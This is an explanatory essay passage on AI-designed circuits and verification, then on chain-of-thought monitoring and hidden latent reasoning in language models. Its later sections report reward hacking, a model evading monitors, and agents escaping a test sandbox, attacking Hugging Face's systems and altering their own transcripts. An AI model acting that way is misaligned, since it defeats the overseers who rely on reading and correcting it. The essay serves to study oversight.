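At 60 gigahertz, a radio wave is 5 millimetres long in air and even shorter on a chip. At these wavelengths, the shape of a piece of metal on the chip determines which frequencies it passes, reflects or radiates. According to *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, engineers typically start from a known arrangement of standard elements and then adjust its dimensions by slow trial and error or from experience. Kaushik Sengupta, who leads this research at Princeton, told Princeton University (2025) that such chips are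 extremely expensive to design and that few people have the skills.

In December 2024, Karahan, Sengupta and colleagues described in *Nature Communications* a method that doesn't use the standard elements. A program divides an area of the chip into a grid and sets each pixel to metal or no metal. A 16-by-16 grid, for example, allows 2²⁵⁶ patterns, or about 10⁷⁷.

Engineers describe such a structure by its scattering parameters. Each port, or connection to the rest of the circuit, can receive a wave and send one out. If a wave of amplitude aⱼ enters at port j and nothing enters elsewhere, the wave that leaves at port i has amplitude bᵢ, and

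Sᵢⱼ = bᵢ / aⱼ

A filter, for example, should have a large S₂₁ at the frequencies it passes and a small one at the others. A full-wave simulator can calculate these numbers for any pattern of metal by solving Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism, but it is too slow to test millions of patterns. The designers therefore train a surrogate, which is a neural network that predicts the simulator's answer from the layout. The whole procedure has five steps:

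1. Simulate many different layouts.
2. Train the surrogate on the results.
3. Let a search program propose layouts, and score them with the surrogate.
4. Simulate the best ones in full.
5. Manufacture a chip and measure it.

The search program can be a genetic algorithm like those that evolved circuits in the 1990s. *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion* (2026) notes that a surrogate can be orders of magnitude faster than full simulation. Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design* reports that the Princeton method produces complex structures in minutes, while conventional algorithms may take weeks.

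The surrogate is also the weakest part of the method. As *Deep Learning Enabled Generalized Synthesis of Multi-Port Electromagnetic Structures and Circuits* acknowledges, an accurate predictor is hard to train for free-form layouts, which have exponentially more degrees of freedom than a template. The search then makes the errors worse, because it favours layouts that the surrogate overrates. Suppose that N layouts are equally good and that the surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The winner's predicted score will then, on average, exceed its true score by up to

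σ √(2 ln N)

With an error of 1 decibel and 10,000 layouts, the limit is 4.3 decibels. An amplifier that falls short by that much delivers less than half the predicted power. Full simulation in step 4 removes most of this error, because nobody chose the layout for its score in the full simulator. Sengupta acknowledges that the method still has pitfalls that human designers must correct.

### Unexplained, but within Maxwell's equations

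Sengupta told Electronics Online that the structures look randomly shaped and that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better". A conventional layout is easier to understand because each element has its own function, and engineers keep the elements far enough apart to consider them separately. In a pixelated layout, neighbouring pieces of metal affect one another strongly, and an individual piece need not have an identifiable function.

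The physics is still ordinary. The designers gave up the catalogue of standard elements but kept the more detailed model underlying it. An engineer can use that model to repeat the calculation with a slightly thicker metal layer or a different insulator. A structure's resonant frequency is roughly proportional to 1/√ε, where ε is the permittivity of the surrounding insulator. If ε turns out 2% too high, a resonance at 60 gigahertz moves down by about 0.6 gigahertz. A designer can therefore estimate the effect of a manufacturing error without understanding the layout. This was impossible for the tone discriminator because its timer was unknown.

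Measurements on finished chips provide independent evidence. The group reported one amplifier in a paper whose title gives its range as 30 to 94 gigahertz, and *AI-Enabled Design Space Discovery and End-to-End Synthesis for RFICs* presents amplifiers between 30 and 120 gigahertz. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, summarizing an article by Sengupta, says the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency, a comparison made by the designers themselves. Electronics For You's *AI Finds RF Chip Designs That Humans Miss* makes the more cautious claim that some of the designs rival or exceed conventional ones.

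A chip can beat its rivals and still miss its predicted performance, so good performance alone does not show that the model was right. Related work on circuit boards provides some evidence about accuracy. In *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion*, the response of the generated designs came within 0.77 ± 1.28 decibels of the target (0.77 decibels is about 19% in power). But a surrogate model predicted that response, so the figure measures how well the program met the target according to the surrogate. The researchers also built two of the designs, one to replace a filter that had broken the manufacturer's rules.

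*Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization using Electro-Optical Electric-Field Measurements* (2026) adds another check by measuring a filter's electric field. An engineer can compare the measured and simulated fields at many points, while a test at the ports shows only the combined effect of the field across the filter. Thompson and Layzell could not make such measurements inside their FPGA.

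A later system, described in *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design*, chooses the circuit's structure as well as the shape of the metal. A Princeton thesis, *Survival of the Fastest* (2026), offers an open-source version of the pixel method, so other laboratories can repeat it. Researchers at the University of Southern California used several metal layers, and USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) reports amplifiers with power efficiency above 30%.

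The most relevant development for verification is a 2026 Princeton conference paper, listed in *K-TRAIL* (2026), whose title refers to a "controllable architectural style from classical to non-intuitive" for low-noise amplifiers. According to Electronics For You, engineers can use the group's framework to trade performance against interpretability. Running it in both styles on the same target would show how much performance is lost by requiring an explainable design. This comparison would hold the physics and the search method constant, which no experiment on the tone discriminator did.

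### Multipliers with fewer gates

Maxwell's equations predict continuous quantities, so a simulated response is always approximate. Digital logic allows exact checks. In 2000 Miller, Job and Vassilev, in *Principles in the Evolutionary Design of Digital Circuits*, reported evolved circuits that multiply two 3-bit numbers with 20% fewer two-input gates than the best conventional design they knew. In the same year Vassilev, Job and Miller (2000), in *Towards the Automatic Design of More Efficient Digital Circuits*, improved on this result and added a 4-bit multiplier. The gate counts of the conventional designs follow from the percentages they gave:

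| Multiplier | Best known conventional design | Evolved design | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-bit | 30 gates | 23 gates | 23.3% |
| 4-bit | 64 gates | 57 gates | 10.9% |

The smaller circuit has 14 AND gates and 9 XOR gates. An XOR gate outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The circuit also needs two inversions, which the count leaves out.

Readers can accept these results without trusting the search that produced them. A 3-bit multiplier has six inputs and so 64 input combinations, each with a six-bit answer. If all 384 output bits are right, the test proves that the circuit multiplies correctly, because a digital circuit without feedback has no memory and always gives the same output for the same inputs. A complete test is quick for a circuit this small, because a computer can store one signal's value for all 64 combinations in a single 64-bit word and then evaluate each gate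 for all of them in one operation.

The saving was seven gates for both multipliers, which is a smaller percentage of the larger one. This is consistent with the search having more trouble with larger circuits, but two circuits are too few to establish a trend. The truth table for the 4-bit multiplier already has 256 input combinations and 2,048 output bits.

Miller and colleagues also hoped to learn general principles from evolved circuits. They argued that someone could infer the ripple-carry principle, in which each stage of an addition passes its carry to the next, by studying the evolved one-bit and two-bit adders. Engineers already knew that principle, so the example shows only that people can sometimes infer a known rule from an evolved circuit. Miller, Kalganova and colleagues proposed using evolution as a "discovery engine" for design principles. The multipliers are useful even if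 nobody finds such a principle in them, because their correctness does not depend on an explanation.

### Proving that two circuits are equivalent

Testing every input combination soon becomes impossible as circuits grow. In *Formal Verification of Candidate Solutions for Post-Synthesis Evolutionary Optimization in Evolvable Hardware*, Vasicek and Sekanina (2011) replaced exhaustive testing with equivalence checking, which chip designers already used. This method compares a candidate with a reference circuit known to be correct.

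The program connects both circuits to the same inputs and joins each pair of corresponding outputs with an XOR gate. The combined circuit, called a miter, outputs 1 only when the two circuits disagree. The program then translates the miter, and the requirement that it output 1, into logical conditions and passes them to a satisfiability solver, which searches for values that meet them all. If the solver finds such values, they include an input on which the circuits differ. If it proves that none exist, the circuits are equivalent.

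Take a reference circuit with inputs a and b, built from three gates: p = a OR b, q = a NAND b (0 only when a and b are both 1), and y = p AND q. Evolution proposes to replace all three gates with a single gate w. The solver receives each gate as a set of clauses, where ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or", and every clause must be true:

| Gate | Clauses |
|---|---|
| p = a OR b | (¬p ∨ a ∨ b), (p ∨ ¬a), (p ∨ ¬b) |
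| q = a NAND b | (¬q ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b), (q ∨ a), (q ∨ b) |
| y = p AND q | (y ∨ ¬p ∨ ¬q), (¬y ∨ p), (¬y ∨ q) |
| The outputs must differ | (y ∨ w), (¬y ∨ ¬w) |

Suppose the proposed gate is w = a OR b. The solver adds the clauses for an OR gate and finds a solution with a = 1, b = 1, p = 1, q = 0, y = 0 and w = 1. The circuits therefore disagree when both inputs are 1, and the program rejects the candidate.

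Now suppose that w = a XOR b, which has the clauses (¬w ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b), (¬w ∨ a ∨ b), (w ∨ ¬a ∨ b) and (w ∨ a ∨ ¬b). The outputs can differ in two ways:

- If y = 1 and w = 0, the clauses for y require p = 1 and q = 1, so exactly one input is 1. But w = 0 requires a and b to be equal, which is a contradiction.
- If y = 0 and w = 1, exactly one input is 1. That makes p = 1 and q = 1, and therefore y = 1, which is again a contradiction.

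No solution exists, so one gate can safely replace three. With two inputs, a four-row table would have given the same answer. The solver has the advantage on larger circuits, where it can eliminate huge groups of inputs with a single contradiction.

Vasicek and Sekanina measured this on parity circuits, which output 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1. The times below are averages for one candidate, and the complete test already includes the 64-bit shortcut and stops at the first wrong answer:

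| Inputs | Complete test | Satisfiability solver |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.04 ms | 0.35 ms |
| 18 | 1.20 ms | 0.72 ms |
| 24 | 139 ms | 0.90 ms |
| 32 | about 57,000 ms (extrapolated) | 1.35 ms |

In some cases, the solver's running time still grows exponentially. No known method of equivalence checking is always fast, and Vasicek and Sekanina warned that theirs could perform badly on multipliers. Large multipliers are therefore among the hardest circuits to check, although evolution had its early success with smaller ones.

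### Evolution with a proof at every step

Vasicek and Sekanina started each run from a correct circuit produced by SIS, a conventional design program. In each generation, the search changed one randomly chosen number in the circuit's description, which could alter a gate's function or one of its connections. A candidate scored zero if the solver found any difference between its outputs and the original's. Otherwise its score depended only on how many gates it used. The search compared only the outputs that the change could affect, which helped make checking about three times faster on average in four test circuits.

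One of those circuits, apex5, has 117 inputs and so about 1.7 × 10³⁵ input combinations. No computer could test them all, but the solver took an average of about 5 milliseconds per candidate. After 12 hours of evolution, the best version had 633 gates instead of 784. Another circuit, apex2, shrank from 235 gates to 98. Vasicek and Sekanina reported an average reduction of 37.8%, although the best results they list for 11 circuits average only about 33%. Running SIS repeatedly on its own output helped only slightly.

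These savings are measured against the results of a much faster program, and a better conventional tool might have found some of them. The parity circuits are a stricter test because their smallest possible size is known for the gates the search could use. Evolution reached the minimum of 76 gates for 20 inputs. For 38 inputs, it reduced 247 gates to 177, still about 20% above the minimum of 148.

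Requiring a proof also restricts how the search can move. The solver returns only yes or no, so a nearly correct circuit scores no better than a useless one. The method therefore needs a working circuit to start from, whereas Miller, Job and Vassilev could award points for each correct output bit. Every later step must also be a correct circuit, so the search cannot reach a better circuit if every route to it passes through an incorrect one. It can still drift, because it accepts changes that leave the number of gates the same, like the neutral mutations that Thompson and colleagues had relied on.

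### AlphaEvolve's rewrite of a Google circuit

The mutations in these experiments are made at random, without any knowledge of circuit design. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose the changes instead. The models receive earlier programs with their scores and suggest edits to the code. Automatic tests score the edited programs, and the best ones become examples for later proposals.

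Google applied AlphaEvolve to an arithmetic circuit that engineers had already heavily optimized. The circuit is in the part of Google's TPU chips that multiplies matrices, a central operation in AI. The goal was to reduce the circuit's area and power consumption without changing its function, and AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits.

Suppose a circuit multiplies two 8-bit numbers and reserves 18 bits for the product. The largest possible product is 255 × 255 = 65,025, which fits into 16 bits, so the top two bits are always 0. A designer can remove them and the gates that process them. This change is easy to prove correct if the inputs are limited to 8 bits, but the proof would rest on a false assumption if another part of the chip could send a larger number.

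Novikov and colleagues wrote that any final proposal had to pass robust verification, and that the TPU's designers confirmed that this change was correct. Google then included it in an upcoming chip. Novikov and colleagues also reported that the programs that later turn the code into gates had independently found the same saving, so AlphaEvolve may not have made the finished chip any smaller or more efficient. Its contribution was to make the improvement earlier, in the source code. The paper gave no figures for area or power.

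The edit was in Verilog, the language hardware engineers normally use, and Novikov and colleagues said this encouraged trust. AlphaEvolve also found a short formula for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Google preferred the formula to a neural network trained by trial and error because it performed better and engineers could interpret it, debug it and predict its behaviour.

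A later update, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reports that the system has become a regular tool for designing TPUs. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, is quoted there calling one of the system's circuits "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that the company put it directly into the next generation's silicon. The update does not identify the circuit, so Dean may mean the 2025 rewrite or a later one. His remark is evidence that a company will manufacture a design its experts find strange. However, the update gives no measurements of the circuit, so it does not show how large the gain was, and it does not describe how Google verified the design.

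### How much novelty remains

Vasicek and Sekanina's circuits and the multipliers show that some of evolution's benefits do not require breaking the digital rules. Human designs are only a few of the circuits in D, the set that obeys those rules. People had worked on small multipliers for decades, and evolution still removed 7 of 30 gates without using an analogue effect. The original argument for unconstrained evolution compared evolved circuits outside D with human circuits inside it, so it could not separate the benefit of allowing more circuits from the benefit of searching more thoroughly.

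The rules still exclude whole kinds of solution. No search inside D could have produced a clockless tone discriminator from 100 fast cells. For a task with an exact digital answer, such as multiplication, that loss may be small, since engineers want the circuit to ignore analogue detail anyway. It is larger for radio, timing and sensing, where the quantities are continuous. One possible compromise for such tasks, as with the pixelated radio chips, is to search within a more detailed abstraction that a simulator can still handle.

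### What a proof of function leaves out

An equivalence proof shows that two circuits give the same outputs for the same inputs, but it doesn't cover delay. Seven XOR gates can compute the parity of eight inputs whether they are arranged in a chain or a balanced tree. If each gate takes 1 nanosecond, the chain takes 7 nanoseconds and the tree takes 3. A solver would accept either circuit as a replacement for the other, even if the clock allowed only 5 nanoseconds, which is too short for the chain.

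The two versions can also differ in how much heat they produce. The power a circuit uses for switching is approximately

P = α C V² f

where C is its capacitance, V the supply voltage, f the clock frequency and α the average number of times per clock cycle that a signal rises from 0 to 1. In the chain, signals reach the later gates at different moments, so the last gate may switch up to seven times before it settles. With equal delays, each gate in the tree switches at most once. A search that counts only gates would rate the two circuits equally.

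Vasicek and Sekanina left out the later stages of design, in which programs fit the gates to a real chip and route the wires between them. In some runs they limited the longest path by arranging the gates in columns. One circuit had 19 columns, so no signal could pass through more than 19 gates. Chip designers normally check timing with separate programs, which work equally well on an evolved circuit because it still obeys the design rules.

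A proof can even recommend removing a gate that the hardware needs. Consider a circuit that passes on a when a control signal s is 1, and b when s is 0:

y = (s AND a) OR (NOT s AND b) OR (a AND b)

The last term never changes the result, so the circuit will still pass a solver's equivalence check if evolution deletes it. But suppose that a and b are both 1 and s falls from 1 to 0. The first term switches off immediately, while the second switches on only after the inverter has produced NOT s. Without the last term, the output briefly drops to 0. A clocked register is unaffected by this glitch, but a circuit that reacts to every change may not be.

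The same gate also makes factory testing harder. The proof covers only the design, so manufacturers check each copy for defects by applying test inputs and comparing the outputs with the correct ones. If a defect holds the output of the extra AND gate at 0, the chip still passes every test of the circuit's function, and the customer receives it without protection against the glitch.

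## AI reasoning in readable text and in hidden activations

Every signal in a chip, even a defective one, stands for 0 or 1 because the design rules fix what the voltages mean. Large language models, the programs behind AI systems such as ChatGPT, run on chips that obey these rules, but nobody chose what the numbers inside a model should mean. Many models write out intermediate steps in ordinary language before they answer. This text works somewhat like a design abstraction, because people can reason about it and it leaves out most of what the model computes. Some researchers have replaced the text with vectors of numbers that the model passes from one step to the next. This could make models faster or more capable, but people can't read the intermediate steps.

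### Why models write their reasoning down

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its output one token at a time. Nearly all leading models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands long, and passes it through a stack of layers. The vectors inside the stack are the model's activations, or hidden states. The program uses the vector from the last layer to calculate a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

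Each layer can also use what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens, but a result from near the top can return to the bottom only as a written token. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, concluded that any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*, today's leading models have around 100 layers. If each layer could carry out one step of a calculation, a model that answered immediately could carry out 100 steps in a row, and one that first wrote 19 tokens could carry out up to 2,000.

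The written steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, serve as working memory. Each token resembles a register in a clocked circuit. Between two tokens, the activations can take any value and nobody has to look at them, like the transient voltages between clock ticks. The program then reduces the result to one token from a fixed list, and the next step starts from that token.

### What a token and a vector can hold

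This reduction discards almost everything in the vector. A choice among 200,000 tokens carries at most

log₂ 200,000 ≈ 17.6 bits

while a hidden vector of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, can hold up to

4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits

or about 3,700 times as much. A model would have to write several pages of text to pass on that many bits.

Both figures are upper limits. Text carries far less information than its limit because each word is partly predictable from the words before it. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives OpenAI's measurement of GPT-4's log-perplexity, which was about 0.91 on the company's main evaluation data. Lower log-perplexity means a model predicts the next token better. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, that corresponds to 0.91 / ln 2 ≈ 1.3 bits per token. A vector is also unlikely to use its full capacity, since later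 layers probably respond in the same way to many slightly different vectors. The comparison shows how narrow the written channel is, but measuring how much a model gains from a wider one requires experiments.

### Coconut

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, tried this with a method they named Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought". Ordinary reasoning turns the top layer's vector h into a token and the token into the next input vector e. Coconut skips both conversions:

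- written reasoning: hₜ → token → eₜ₊₁
- latent (hidden) reasoning: eₜ₊₁ = hₜ

After a fixed number of these continuous thoughts, the model goes back to writing text. Passing vectors directly from one step to the next also helps with training, because the gradient can flow through every step instead of being blocked by the discrete choice of a token.

Training began with ordinary written solutions. At each later stage, the researchers replaced one more written step with one or two continuous thoughts. They scored the model only on the remaining text, so these vectors had to help predict that text but did not have to encode the deleted steps.

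The base model was GPT-2, which was small and already old. The problem sets included GSM8k, which contains school-level maths questions, and ProsQA, in which the model must find a path through a network of invented categories using statements such as "every yumpus is a rempus".

| Method | GSM8k accuracy | Tokens | ProsQA accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 25.0 | 77.5% | 49.4 |
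| Answer only | 16.5% | 2.2 | 76.7% | 8.2 |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 8.2 | 97.0% | 14.2 |
| Coconut's stages, with pause tokens instead of vectors | 24.1% | 2.2 | 96.6% | 8.2 |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 8.2 | 76.1% | 14.2 |

On ProsQA, Coconut beat written reasoning by almost 20 percentage points with less than a third of the tokens. But the version with pause tokens, which carry no thoughts from one step to the next, did equally well within the margin of error, so the staged training must have produced nearly all of that gain. On the maths questions, the vectors added 10 points over the pause tokens, but written reasoning was still almost 9 points better than Coconut. The clearest benefit was efficiency, since Coconut reached about four fifths of the accuracy of written reasoning on these questions with a third of the tokens.

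Without the training stages, Coconut did no better than a model that gave only the answer. It had to learn from written steps before it could learn to reason without words, whereas Thompson's search started from random strings and needed no conventional circuit to imitate.

Hao and colleagues also examined what the vectors contained. They made the model switch to text after one or two continuous thoughts and measured how likely it was to name each category next. In one problem, the most likely category after one thought was "lempus", with a probability of 0.33. After two thoughts it was "rorpus", on a different branch, with a probability of 0.87. They concluded that a vector can keep several possible paths open, while written reasoning has to commit to one.

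### Later tests of latent reasoning

If the vectors hold a search through many paths, removing them should ruin the answer. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) summarises earlier tests on Coconut and CODI, a 2025 successor, in which removing the vectors changed little, especially in logical problems. With Coconut, even giving the model the vectors from a different question made little difference. The patterns that Hao and colleagues found may therefore exist without the model using them to reach its answer. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) describes another reported failure, in which distinct reasoning paths collapsed into a single interpretation.

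CODI still depends on written reasoning during training. According to *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a "teacher" reasons in text, and a "student" learns to give the correct answer while matching the teacher's hidden states at certain steps. That study ran both methods on models with at most 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that existing methods typically use only about 10 latent tokens. Such short chains take little compute, but they are weak evidence of how the methods would handle problems that take thousands of written tokens.

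The vectors in some newer methods do carry part of the reasoning. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* presents one such method, FLaRe, and tests it by giving the model one question together with the vector it produced for a paired question. If the vector matters, the answer should shift towards the paired question's answer. Replacing the vectors with zeros also made FLaRe's answers less accurate.

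### The case for keeping reasoning readable

*Ulterior Motives* (2026) traces the efficiency of continuous thoughts and the worry about them to the same cause, which is that the model never converts them into words. Korbak and colleagues, a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had set out what would be lost. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The most severe harms an AI system could cause, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, probably require long planning.
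2. In a transformer, long planning has to pass through the written text.
3. People can usually understand this text, because models learn to write from human language.
4. A monitor that reads the text can therefore catch some dangerous plans before the model carries them out.

They qualified most of these steps themselves. Some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, and more will fall into this group as models get better at reasoning without text. A model could use ordinary words with private meanings, or write down harmless reasoning and leave the rest in its activations.

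*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes experiments that cut off a model's written reasoning early to test whether it could already answer. One model scored 0.38 for reasoning ahead of its text on school-level maths, but only 0.03 on competition problems. The text is often unnecessary for easy questions, but the model seems to rely on it for hard ones.

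Monitoring has also worked in practice. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" while exploiting a flaw in their scoring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) concludes that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

The text stays informative partly because of a training rule that serves as a design rule. Developers reward the final answer and avoid grading the reasoning. If they rewarded reasoning that looked harmless, they might get harmless-looking text from a model that still behaved badly. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally broken this rule with several models. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects that enough pressure of this kind would reduce monitorability. A reviewer at Redwood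 Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused.

### Whether the text has to be faithful

Critics object that a model's written explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. Hao and colleagues mention earlier findings that a model can write one line of reasoning while using another. The experiments with shortened reasoning also suggest that, on easy questions, the text may only spell out an answer the model has already computed.

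*Monitoring Monitorability* replies that any partial observation of a model has this weakness, including a record of some of its activations. The paper argues that most practical purposes do not require faithfulness. An observer only needs to identify some property of the model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. If a monitor caught 50% of harmful actions by watching what a model does, and 90% when it also read the reasoning, the text would be valuable even if it left out most of the computation. Thompson and Layzell had made a similar case for partial explanations of a circuit.

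*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring parts of monitorability directly, with scores for legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer.

The reply is convincing where a model leaves things out by accident, but weaker where the text is meant to mislead, because a monitor's success on ordinary behaviour does not predict its success against deliberate evasion. In July 2026, for example, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, much of what people know about the attack comes from the agents' chains of thought. But Henry's *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026)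 reports that the agents had also researched how to alter their own transcripts. METR, which evaluates AI models, found successful small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it examined and could not rule out better-hidden ones.

### GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described models' difficulty controlling their written reasoning as reassuring, since a model that cannot shape its reasoning cannot easily hide anything in it. Six months later, the company released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had better control over its written reasoning, was less likely to include incriminating information in it, and sometimes evaded monitors when testers pushed it to. The company's technical documentation, quoted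 in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

OpenAI added that these findings came largely from tests in which the model had been told to evade monitoring. It found no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking text, and in its other tests Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. These results are not fully independent, however, because a model that can sometimes hide what it is doing is harder to test for good behaviour.

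Part of the change may come from Astra's design. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, describes a technique called recurrent depth, or looping, in which vectors pass through the same block of layers more than once before the model writes a token. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) counts both looped transformers and Coconut as latent reasoning models. Unlike Coconut, Astra still writes a chain of thought, and looping only lets it do more computation between tokens.

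Understanding AI explains that 100 layers used twice may reason nearly as well as 200 separate layers, while taking up less memory. Kahn reports that in some studies looped models, which reuse layers in this way, matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing. Reusing layers cannot explain all of that reduction, because 100 layers used twice perform about as many calculations as 200 used once. Shorter written reasoning may explain some of it.

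Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the depth of computation in Astra was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If the depth doubled, by the earlier arithmetic a calculation of 2,000 dependent steps would need about 10 tokens instead of 20, so the chain of thought would be sparser but would not disappear. Understanding AI also cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without written steps were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Fable 5.1. If Fable solved 20% of such tasks, Astra would solve about 68%, so a doubling of depth may understate the change.

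The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). According to Kahn, several experts worried less about Astra itself than about competitors going further. Pachocki was in an awkward position because he had co-written the 2025 paper with Korbak. That paper had asked developers to report changes of this kind, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and a third researcher, for reasons the two sides dispute. In an open letter, the three argued that companies should not reduce monitorability further while they rely on it for safety.

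OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) measured how well models reason without text and how well they control the text they write. Some architectural changes improved reasoning without text, but so did better prediction of the training data. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models can both increase control over the text. These findings partly support Pachocki's statement in September that monitoring might get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Simply returning to the older architecture therefore looks insufficient. It would slow the loss of monitorability, but each improvement in prediction would still add to that loss.

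OpenAI calls the two measurements imperfect stand-ins for monitorability. Inc. Russia reports that in some tests, models with more control over their text were no better at evading monitors. It also describes an earlier OpenAI finding that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger one with a short chain. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing, so a company can get somewhat more readable reasoning by paying for the extra computing.

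### Where the hardware parallel fails

Training a language model most resembles evolving a circuit in the freedom it gives the optimizer. It rewards the answer and does not penalize any route the model takes to it inside its activations. The loss of verifiability is different, however, because a language model has no counterpart to stray capacitance.

The tone discriminator depended on the individual chip as well as its configuration bits. A language model's parameters define the same calculation in every copy, so testers can combine results from thousands of copies. Latent reasoning may even be easier to repeat than written reasoning. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) notes that a model generates its continuous thoughts deterministically, whereas it often picks written tokens partly at random.

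This reproducibility comes from the digital rules that still govern the chips, so engineers lose only the readable text. If the same model ran on Wright and colleagues' crystal, they would also lose the exact copies.

Activations are also easier to record, because a program can save every one without affecting the result, whereas probing the tone discriminator could disturb it. David Bau, who studies the inside of neural networks, told Mounk in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that looking at billions of signals takes only minutes, and that the difficulty lies in making sense of them. His problem differs from that of Thompson and Layzell, who lacked measurements of their circuit's timer. Partial readings are already in use at OpenAI, whose monitoring includes probes that look for patterns in activations, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety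 checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

Latent reasoning is thus fully modelled but unexplained, like the pixelated radio chips. However, its mathematical description helps less than Maxwell's equations helped the chip designers, who had to check a few numbers over a known range of frequencies. There are about 10⁵³⁰ possible 100-token prompts, and a program can calculate the model's response to any one of them but not to all. Also, no one can write "causes no harm" as a truth table for a solver to check.

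Language was also never as strict a constraint on models as digital logic is on circuits. Amplification keeps a logic gate's output valid, but nothing in a transformer forces a word in the chain of thought to mean what it means to a reader. Words keep their meaning because the model learned to use them that way from human text, and further training can change this. Even a model with a very readable chain of thought computes each token through about 100 unreadable layers.

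Exact repetition has practical limits too. Computers round each sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and that tiny change can affect which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Investigators also need access to the model. Henry reports that after the Hugging Face attack, METR could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either.

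## Ways to limit an optimizer's freedom or check its output

Investigators who cannot rerun a model struggle to explain its behaviour after an accident, so researchers also look for ways to limit an optimizer beforehand or check its output. The evolved circuits became a common example in this debate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used them to show that a search may use means its designers never considered, in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book about the risks of machines far more intelligent than people. How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots* calls his mention of the evolved radio a passing reference, but recommends the story for explaining the issues to people who aren't AI experts. A forum post, *Surprising examples of non-human optimization*, also credits Bostrom with describing the tone discriminator, and predicts that such solutions will make much of technology impossible for people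 to understand.

The circuits support Bostrom's point well, since nobody had planned for a copper track to act as an aerial, but they are weaker evidence about how a dangerous AI system would behave. Half of Layzell's runs did produce oscillators, and the radios failed at the task, although How We Get To Next reports that the software built a radio instead of an oscillator. Evolution also found the aerial through random mutations, whereas an AI system that plans could look for such means on purpose. For an AI system too, a list of forbidden means will probably be incomplete. Layzell had excluded mains hum, and his circuits picked up signals from computers instead.

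An engineer can respond by allowing fewer kinds of solution, by searching less hard among them, or by checking whatever the search returns.

### Restricting the space of solutions

Restricting an optimizer to designs that lack a dangerous property guarantees that its result will lack it too, even with unlimited tests and a badly chosen score. For example, requiring a common clock would have made the tone discriminator's timer useless, because the timer affected the output through brief oscillations that clocked registers would not have captured.

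The restriction removes novelty for the same reason. If D is the allowed set, U the set of everything the hardware accepts and f the score, the engineer gives up

loss = max f over U − max f over D

This loss may be small for a multiplier, but it was nearly the whole score for the clockless tone discriminator. Engineers usually can't calculate the loss in advance, because they would have to do the search of U that they wanted to avoid.

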